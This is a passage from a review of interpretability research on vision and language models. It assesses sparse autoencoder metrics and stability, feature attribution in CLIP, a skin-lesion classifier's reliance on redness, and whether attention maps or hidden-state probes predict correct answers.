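Metrics for image models have similar problems. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) trained SAEs on patch vectors from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. To measure interpretability, they had a captioning model describe each square of an image. A language model then inferred each feature's concept from the captions and activations of five images, and predicted the feature's activations on ten others. The score is the correlation between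 predicted and actual activations, and the researchers validated it in a user study. The usual metrics, including reconstruction, sparsity, overlap between directions and the monosemanticity score, did not correlate with this score or with one another.

### Features that a rewording switches off

A genuine feature can still fall below the TopK cut-off for a particular input. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) measures how often this happens to text features when the text is paraphrased. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it stays active on a paraphrase, given that it was active on the original.

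In one experiment, SAEs were trained on GPT-2 with three values of K and three dictionary widths. For rare features, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at K = 32 to 0.591 at K = 64 and 0.497 at K = 128. Dictionary width had little effect. Reconstruction improved as K grew, so a researcher who chose K by reconstruction error would end up with the least reliable rare features.

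Allowing more features makes them less dependable because scores crowd together near the cut-off. At K = 128, more than half of the inputs had a gap of less than 0.01 between the last feature kept and the first one dropped, compared with 10% at K = 32, so a tiny shift in scores could swap them. In one case, a feature ranked 128th, only 0.022 above the cut-off, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the content. Of the active features closest to the cut-off, 94.1% disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

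Some of these losses may be correct, since a rare feature could respond to a particular word that the paraphrase removed. Huang and colleagues added a training penalty so that features active on the original text would still score above their nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, rare-feature sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction was almost as good as before. On Gemma-2-9B, where far fewer scores lay near the cut-off, the penalty didn't help.

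The experiment could also be run on images, with slightly cropped or brightened photographs in place of paraphrases. If the result carries over, cropping the beach photograph could remove "running" from its list of features while barely changing its embedding. The concern is greatest for SAEs that allow many active features per token, such as the 256 that Zhang and colleagues used in LLaVA-NeXT.

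### Another run, another dictionary

Changing only the random starting weights also changes the features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the same layer of a small Pythia model, with the same data in the same order. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

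The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. Wider dictionaries and larger values of K lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. Older SAEs that use a penalty instead of TopK overlapped more. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses features that people would find useful.

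The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on, and two SAEs can score similarly with mostly different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on language models with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction and probing, but only 2% of its features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

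*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a milder interpretation. Suppose twenty true features all lie in one plane of the embedding space. Many different pairs of directions can describe every point in that plane, so each SAE training run may learn a different set of directions that covers it. In a simulation with 80 ordinary features and 20 in a shared plane, the ordinary ones were recovered in nearly every run and the others about a quarter of the time. The plane would then be a property of the model, while the individual directions inside it would depend on the training run. This is a reasonable defence of the SAE as a whole, but it means the features in the plane can't each be treated as a separate unit with its own name.

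### Directions built from real embeddings

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to fix instability, and they did so on image models. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, the average cosine between paired directions from different runs was 0.54. They argue that ordinary training allows directions to point anywhere, including places where no real embedding lies. Their SAE builds each direction from real data:

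$$d_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\, c_j + \Lambda_k, \qquad W_{kj} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j W_{kj} = 1$$

The c_j are 32,000 cluster centres of the embeddings, so the sum is a weighted average of typical patches. The small correction Λ_k lets the direction move slightly away from that average, since the SAE reconstructs less well without it. On DINOv2, stability rose to 0.93 and the reconstructed variance stayed at 89%.

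Directions can be highly stable without being right. An SAE that used the same frozen random dictionary in every run would have a stability of exactly 1. Some of the improvement may also come from initialisation, since the published code starts each direction at one of the cluster centres. Runs that share their centres would begin with the same dictionary.

A comparison with the model's own weights is more convincing. Fel and colleagues measured how closely the nearest dictionary feature matched the direction that an image classifier's last layer uses for each class. With 32,000 features, the average alignment rose from 0.29 to 0.50 on a vision transformer and from 0.17 to 0.56 on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Those directions belong to the model, since it uses them to choose its answers, but the features still match them only partially.

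Another test used collages of four objects to check whether some feature was active exactly when a given object was present. On SigLIP, accuracy rose from 83% with TopK to 96%. Because the sets contained 9 to 20 kinds of object, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. The ordinary TopK SAE was therefore not far above this baseline, and the improvement is larger than it looks.

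### How strong is the case for SAEs?

Defenders of SAEs can point out that the strongest features recur across training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that the features that recurred in all nine runs included the most frequently active ones, and the strongest features that Papadimitriou and colleagues found in SigLIP 2 also recurred. In the synthetic test, too, the true features that SAEs recovered were the frequent ones. Recurrence shows that a feature doesn't depend on the SAE's starting weights, but it doesn't show whether the feature comes from the model or the data. An SAE trained on a random transformer would probably also find a feature for a common word in every run. This defense also doesn't cover rare features, which are often the reason for training a large dictionary.

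Another argument that sparse features belong to the model is that deleting or steering them changes its output in the expected way. Pach and colleagues made LLaVA write about pencils by increasing the activation of a pencil feature, which is hard to explain if the model doesn't use that direction. However, the soft-frozen dictionary worked as well as a trained one for editing Gemma's answers. The editing test learns which features to swap, and with 32 times as many directions as dimensions, several poorly chosen directions can add up to a useful change. Repeating the steering experiment on LLaVA with a soft-frozen dictionary would show how much of the effect depends on learning the directions.

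Defenders are also right that a failing metric doesn't make the features unreal. Heap and colleagues say their result does not imply that SAEs on trained models fail to learn meaningful features, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing evaluation methods. But much of the evidence that features are real came from these metrics, so when a metric fails, that evidence is lost too. The defenders' reply also doesn't apply to the synthetic experiment, because there the researchers knew the true features and could count how many the SAEs had missed.

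Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) give the best answer to the metric problem in their study of image encoders, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of images that people had labelled with attributes, such as a bird's striped belly. For each attribute, they chose the small group of features whose combined activity best matched the labels, and subtracted the match that an untrained SAE achieves, because a large dictionary will contain some good matches by chance. They then generated pairs of images that differ in one attribute and checked whether the matching features switched on or off when that attribute changed.

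Only these two of the measures they tested reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changed images, so they recommend moderate sizes. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, but only by eye. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

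Both comparisons randomise the SAE and keep the trained encoder, so they show that training the SAE adds something. They can't show whether a striped-belly feature comes from what CLIP learned or from stripes in the pixels. That would require the corresponding test on a CLIP encoder with random weights.

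## What happens when several methods are applied to the same model?

Even if CLIP learned a genuine feature for dogs, that feature may have had little effect on the beach photograph's score of 0.31. To find which features matter to a score, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) combined decomposition with attribution in *From What to How*. They trained TopK SAEs on the class-token vectors from CLIP's last layer, with 30,000 features and 64 active per image, and divided each match score among the features instead of the pixels.

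### Dividing a match score among features

A common shortcut, the Logit Lens, measures how well a feature's direction matches the caption:

$$\text{LogitLens}_j = \cos(v_j, t)$$

Here t is the caption's vector, and v_j is the direction of feature j after CLIP's final steps have mapped it into the space shared with text. The value is the same for every photograph, so it doesn't reflect how strong the feature is in a particular photograph or which other features are active there.

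Dreyer and colleagues instead estimate how much the score y would lose if the feature's strength a_j were zero. An exact answer takes a separate calculation for every feature, whereas one gradient gives an estimate for all of them:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \;\approx\; a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Written out, this "activation times gradient" contains the Logit Lens and a correction:

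$$R_j \approx s_j\,\big(\cos(v_j, t) - y\,\cos(v_j, u)\big)$$

where u is the image vector and s_j is a positive factor that grows with a_j. (The derivation treats one bias term in CLIP's last normalisation step as negligible.)

The correction is needed because a cosine depends only on direction, so a feature raises the score only if it turns the image vector towards the caption. Suppose the score is 0.30, and a feature for "outdoor photograph" has a cosine of 0.20 with the caption and 0.80 with the image vector. The bracket is 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.80 = −0.04, so this feature lowers the score slightly, although the Logit Lens gives it +0.20. For a "dog" feature with cosines of 0.40 and 0.50, the bracket is 0.25, so that feature raises the score.

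The credits of all the image vector's parts, including the SAE's constant and its reconstruction error, add up to zero, because lengthening the whole vector leaves its cosine with the caption unchanged. They are therefore not shares of the score.

Credits can also mislead about large changes, such as removing a feature entirely. Suppose an image vector has a strength of 1 for "dog" and 0.5 for "beach", in perpendicular directions, and the caption vector is (0.8, 0.6) in the same coordinates. The score is 0.98. The credits are −0.07 for "dog" and +0.07 for "beach", because "dog" is already slightly too strong in the image vector to match the caption. But removing "dog" cuts the score to 0.60. With 64 active features, most contribute a much smaller part of the vector than "dog" does here, so credits should usually estimate the effect of removal better.

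### Which ranking predicts the effect of deletion?

Dreyer and colleagues tested the credits on 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes, using the class names as captions. They set the ten highest-ranked features to zero one after another and recorded the score. They also ran the matching insertion test.

The comparison covered six rankings: activation times gradient, activation times Logit Lens, the Logit Lens alone, activation alone, integrated gradients, and a random order. The random order did worst throughout. Activation times gradient did well on both tests, and activation times Logit Lens matched it on deletion but often fell behind on insertion. Integrated gradients was generally best once many features had been removed, which fits the dog-and-beach example, but it took ten gradient calculations instead of one.

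Ranking features by activation alone did badly. In the two larger CLIP models, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the score or lowered it. So activations of 0.22 for "dog" and 0.17 for "beach" don't show which feature mattered more for a particular caption.

The Logit Lens did best in one setting. Dreyer and colleagues also ranked features by their average credit over a set of reference images, then deleted the same features from every photograph of a class. The gradient-based rankings worked well when the reference images came from that class. With 500 random images instead, every ranking that depended on reference images got much worse, and the Logit Lens, which needs none, came first.

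In generative models too, how strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to how much it affects the answer. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, trained SAEs on image and text tokens inside Qwen and Gemma vision-language models. They ranked features by how much of a training example's estimated influence on the answer passes through each one. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, deleting the top 256 features by this ranking changed 38.3% of Gemma's answers, while deleting the 256 most active features changed 8.3%.

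### Matches made for the wrong reason

Dreyer and colleagues used the credits to find errors. For each ImageNet class, they took about 200 photographs and computed the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of every feature's credit. They then looked at photographs of other things that nonetheless scored high for the class name, and computed

$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

They flagged features with z above 3 and inspected them by hand. The inspection is essential because a feature that is nearly always inactive for a class has a tiny σ_j, so even a small credit can give a large z.

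For one CLIP model this produced 232 failure cases. Of these, 76 involved words with two meanings, such as "crane", and 78 involved compound names, such as "Egyptian cat". Another 21 came from text printed in the picture, and 57 from spurious correlations with things that tend to appear alongside the class.

The researchers then measured how well CLIP's scores separated real members of a class from the misleading photographs, as an area under the curve. Better prompts helped with some failures:

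| Kind of failure | Gain from adding a template | Gain from a fuller class name | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with two meanings | 0.020 | 0.135 | 0.151 |
| Compound names | −0.001 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| Printed text | 0.063 | 0.068 | 0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

They also trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings, which replaces the caption's vector with learned weights. The classifiers handled ambiguous names and printed text better, while the text prompts handled spurious correlations better. A classifier trained on pictures of birds doesn't use the word "crane", so the word's ambiguity doesn't affect it, but it also learns whatever usually accompanies the bird in its training photographs.

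However, the choice of test cases exaggerates the contrast. The researchers found the ambiguous names by looking for errors that text prompts produce. The spurious correlations include 50 that an earlier study had collected from ImageNet, the classifiers' training dataset.

### Red skin and melanoma

In their medical example, Dreyer and colleagues applied all three families of methods to one model, WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for photographs of skin. They trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions, using 3,629 photographs of melanoma and 4,000 of other lesions. Their ranking of features took account of how strong each feature was in the photographs, unlike the ranking for blonde hair in the CelebA test. Two of the features with the most credit for "not melanoma" responded to red or pink skin, and they accounted for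 4.9% and 2.8% of the total on average.

The researchers tested this by doubling the red channel of the test photographs. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had become more likely to call any lesion harmless, as expected from the credits. Dreyer and colleagues describe the redness as a background artifact, but the edit reddened both the lesion and the skin around it, so the test can't show which of the two the classifier used.

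To repair the classifier, they computed the difference between the average embeddings of very red and barely red non-melanoma photographs, and added random multiples of this vector to the embeddings during training, which made redness a less useful clue. Reddening the photographs lowered the new classifier's melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 points for the original.

The classifier's accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem. A saliency map might not have revealed it either, because a red tint covers the whole picture and leaves no particular region to highlight.

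After the repair, the feature for red tones counted towards melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues note that this could be medically valid if the feature responds to the lesion itself, since some melanomas are red. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world for others to check, but can't support it by itself, however accurate the model and however faithful the explanation. Dermatologists would therefore need to determine what red tones indicate about a lesion.

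### Does sharp attention mean a right answer?

People who use a generative model often want to know whether its answer is right, and a map that focuses tightly on the relevant object looks like a reason for trust. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They measured how spread out the attention over the patches was with its entropy,

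$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

where m_s is the share of attention on patch s, and they also counted the separate clusters of highly attended patches. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with a correct answer was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of clusters. A classifier trained on 11 such attention features predicted correctness with an accuracy of 52% to 55%, where guessing gives 50% if right and wrong answers are equally common.

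Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. The paper gives no figure for masking random patches, so part of the loss may come simply from hiding almost a third of the picture.

Other signals predicted correctness better. These are the areas under the curve on a hard version of the object-presence benchmark POPE:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
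|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Probe on hidden states, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

Attention maps predicted correctness better when a larger probe used all of them. For LLaVA, Mann and colleagues concatenated the attention maps of all 32 layers into a vector of 18,432 numbers and trained a small neural network on it. The network scored 0.725, compared with 0.620 for a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state and 0.956 for one on the best layer's. Attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but a person could not see it by looking at one map.

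These probe scores need the usual caution because the paper reports no control task. Qwen2-VL answers 87.4% of the POPE questions correctly, so if a fifth of the 1,000 questions formed the test set, as the paper's description implies, the 0.971 was measured on a set with about 25 wrong answers. If most of the model's errors are objects it wrongly reports as present, a probe could also get part of its score by detecting that the model is about to say "yes".

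The probe's advantage was smaller on other benchmarks, and PaliGemma's own confidence beat the probe on VQA v2 (0.892 against 0.795) and TextVQA (0.859 against 0.806).

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same conclusions, but it doesn't count as a replication because it is a companion paper by largely the same people, with the same models and data. In it, the probe beat confidence in three of six comparisons on VQA v2 and TextVQA. Its three probe scores for the 90 open-ended questions of LLaVA-Bench are identical to its scores for POPE. One of them is 0.738 for PaliGemma, where the first paper has 0.834. Both figures are for the same test of the same model, so at least one must be wrong.

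Mann and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind the probe's success. In LLaVA's layer 31, disabling the five neurons with the largest probe weights lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, a net loss of four answers out of 200, while disabling five random neurons changed nothing. In PaliGemma, disabling the top ten neurons lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and disabling a random 1,000 of the layer's 2,048 neurons lowered it by one point. The researchers conclude that LLaVA depends on a small circuit late in the network, while PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL spread the information widely. This difference between models is plausible, but samples of 100 to 200 questions are too small to establish it.

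Attention and correctness do not always match, because an attention map shows where the model's information came from, while the probe examines how the model interpreted that information. In about 15% of LLaVA's errors, attention was sharply focused on the right object. In one, the model attended only to a chair and denied that there was a chair. In about 22% of its correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly for questions that depend on the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

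The outputs of attention heads are more informative than attention maps. *VIB-Probe* (2026) uses these outputs, taken from all layers, to detect false statements about pictures. The outputs include information from the value vectors, which attention maps leave out.

The best layer for a probe depends on the task. Mann and colleagues recommend monitoring layers near the end, such as layer 31 of 32 in LLaVA. In *CLOSE* (2026), which predicts whether an object mentioned in a model's text is in the picture, hidden states from about halfway through each model worked best. Both results can be right because the first study reads the state behind a yes-or-no answer, while the second reads the state at the first token of an object's name.

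*CLOSE* also compares its scores with the model's answers when it is asked directly whether the object is there. The riskiest 35% of mentions, ranked by these scores, included 68% to 82% of the false objects that the model confidently affirmed, but only 17% to 29% of the real objects that it affirmed. When the hidden states and the model's answer conflict, the hidden states are more often right.

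### Do sparse features make better probes?

Compared with a probe on the raw vector, a probe on SAE features can use a handful of features that people can name, and it should need fewer examples to learn if those features match real concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page.

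For each task, the researchers chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear classifier to them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods applied to the raw vectors, including a linear probe, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. Reporting the best test score among many SAEs would favour SAEs unfairly, so they picked one method per task by its score on separate validation data and recorded that method's test score. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

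With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. SAE probes didn't improve the average score there either. They also did no better than a linear probe when up to half of the training labels were random, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

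The feature descriptions helped with diagnosis. One probe that detected the phrase "living room" relied on eight features, including one for scientific equipment. When OpenAI's o1 ranked the features by the relevance of their descriptions, keeping only the best one raised the score on altered texts by 0.024. Keeping fewer features in a similar way raised the score on a logical entailment task by 0.052. But simple methods without SAEs did as well at finding mislabelled data and accidental clues in a dataset.

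The closest repeat on multimodal models is a side check by Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. They trained 18 SAEs on each of three image encoders and fitted linear probes to recognise 100 kinds of object:

| Encoder | Probe on the embedding (%) | Probe on the best SAE (%) | Probe on the worst SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
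| CLIP | 89.83 | 88.24 | 56.45 |
| BLIP2 | 96.49 | 95.47 | 89.42 |
| DINOv3 | 93.08 | 92.36 | 89.80 |

No SAE's features supported a probe as good as one trained on the original embedding. Both probes test whether the category can be read from the vector, so the gap is a real loss of accessible information. It was largest for CLIP with 10 active features. The probes used every SAE feature rather than a selected few, and there was plenty of data, so the comparison doesn't cover the difficult conditions in which SAEs were supposed to help. Fitting also stopped after at most 25 rounds, which may have limited the performance of probes on very wide SAEs.

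Filus and Pokuciński also deleted the features with the largest probe weights for a class. Deleting only the top feature reduced accuracy on that class more in SAEs that scored higher on the monosemanticity measure of Pach and colleagues (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88). So using sparse features lowered accuracy somewhat but made it easier to remove one category at a time.

There is less evidence for generative models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tests image encoders quantitatively, but describes its experiments on LLaVA as preliminary and qualitative. In those experiments, a picture of an ImageNet class and text about it usually activated some of the same features.

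### When two explanations disagree

Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the typical rank correlation was below 0.5, even between methods that people treat as interchangeable. It argues that a disagreement reveals an error only if both methods explain the same output, divide it among the same parts, start from the same baseline and treat missing parts in the same way. If two runs of integrated gradients with identical settings disagree, the method is unstable, but integrated gradients and a Shapley method with different baselines need not agree.

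By this rule, most conflicts between explanations of CLIP come from using the methods to answer different questions. An attention rollout map and a gradient map of the dog photograph can differ because only the gradient map depends on the caption. The repaired maps of Bilgiç and colleagues differ from the originals because they explain the score of an edited caption. In the example with the vector (0.8, 0.6), the gradient gives "dog" negative credit and deletion gives it large positive credit. Both are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change and deletion measures the effect of a large one.

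However, the rule should not excuse claims that have failed tests. Someone who treats a feature's strength as a measure of its importance is predicting what deleting the feature would do, and the experiments on CLIP and Gemma contradict that prediction. Someone who presents a sharp attention map as evidence that an answer is correct is also making a testable claim, and that claim failed its test, although the map may record attention accurately.

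### Should models be interpretable from the start?

Some researchers conclude from problems like these that explaining finished models is the wrong approach. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing makes a model's directions line up with human concepts or its response to a blanked-out input meaningful. They set two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first is agreement. If an explanation predicts that an edit will change the output by Δ̂ and the real change is Δ, then

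$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

for some small tolerance ξ. The second is validity, which requires that the model met edits of this kind in training. A grey patch over the dog fails the second condition, because CLIP's training pictures had no such patches.

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that built a model to meet both conditions. Steerling-8B is a language model with an extra layer of about 33,000 named concepts just before it chooses a word. The score of each candidate word is a plain sum,

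$$\ell = \sum_c \phi_c + \rho$$

with one term φ_c per concept and a remainder ρ for everything else. If "sports" contributes 2.5 to the score of "goal", deleting it lowers that score by exactly 2.5, without the error that a gradient estimate brings. Training also hides random words, so a hidden word is a familiar input. On average benchmark performance, the model comes within about 10% of open models of similar size whose training used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

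Madsen and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees a post-hoc explanation will succeed, though they grant that each kind can in principle. This is a strong argument against taking a probe score or a heat map at face value, but it doesn't show that no post-hoc explanation can be trusted. Agreement can be measured on a finished model, as Dreyer and colleagues did by deleting features in order and by reddening the skin photographs. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that favours built-in designs, also accepts that interventions on a finished model give locally faithful explanations. Its remaining objection is that many small causal findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

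Built-in designs have their own faithfulness problems. The concept labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender, a failure known as concept leakage. The sum would still be exact, but the label would be incomplete, just as an SAE feature for branches can be labelled as a bird. If all information must pass through named concepts, the model loses whatever they leave out, so designers often add a side channel for unnamed information. Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee to particular questions about the model and don't claim that people can understand every part of it.

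They also object that two equally accurate models can produce contradictory explanations. That is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn about skin cancer from a model, but not for someone who wants to know why a particular copy of CLIP matched a photograph with a caption. Two models that work differently ought to have different explanations.

Steerling-8B handles only text, and building a new model doesn't explain the CLIP encoders already in use inside LLaVA and other systems. The nearest image-text counterpart is *Sparse CLIP* (2026), which trains CLIP to produce sparse embeddings. According to the paper, its features still perform well on downstream tasks, unlike SAE features, and they represent both images and text because the matching loss trains them directly. The sparse features are the embedding, so there is no reconstruction error. They still need names, which can be wrong,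 and a list of active features in the final embedding doesn't show how the encoder computed them from the pixels.
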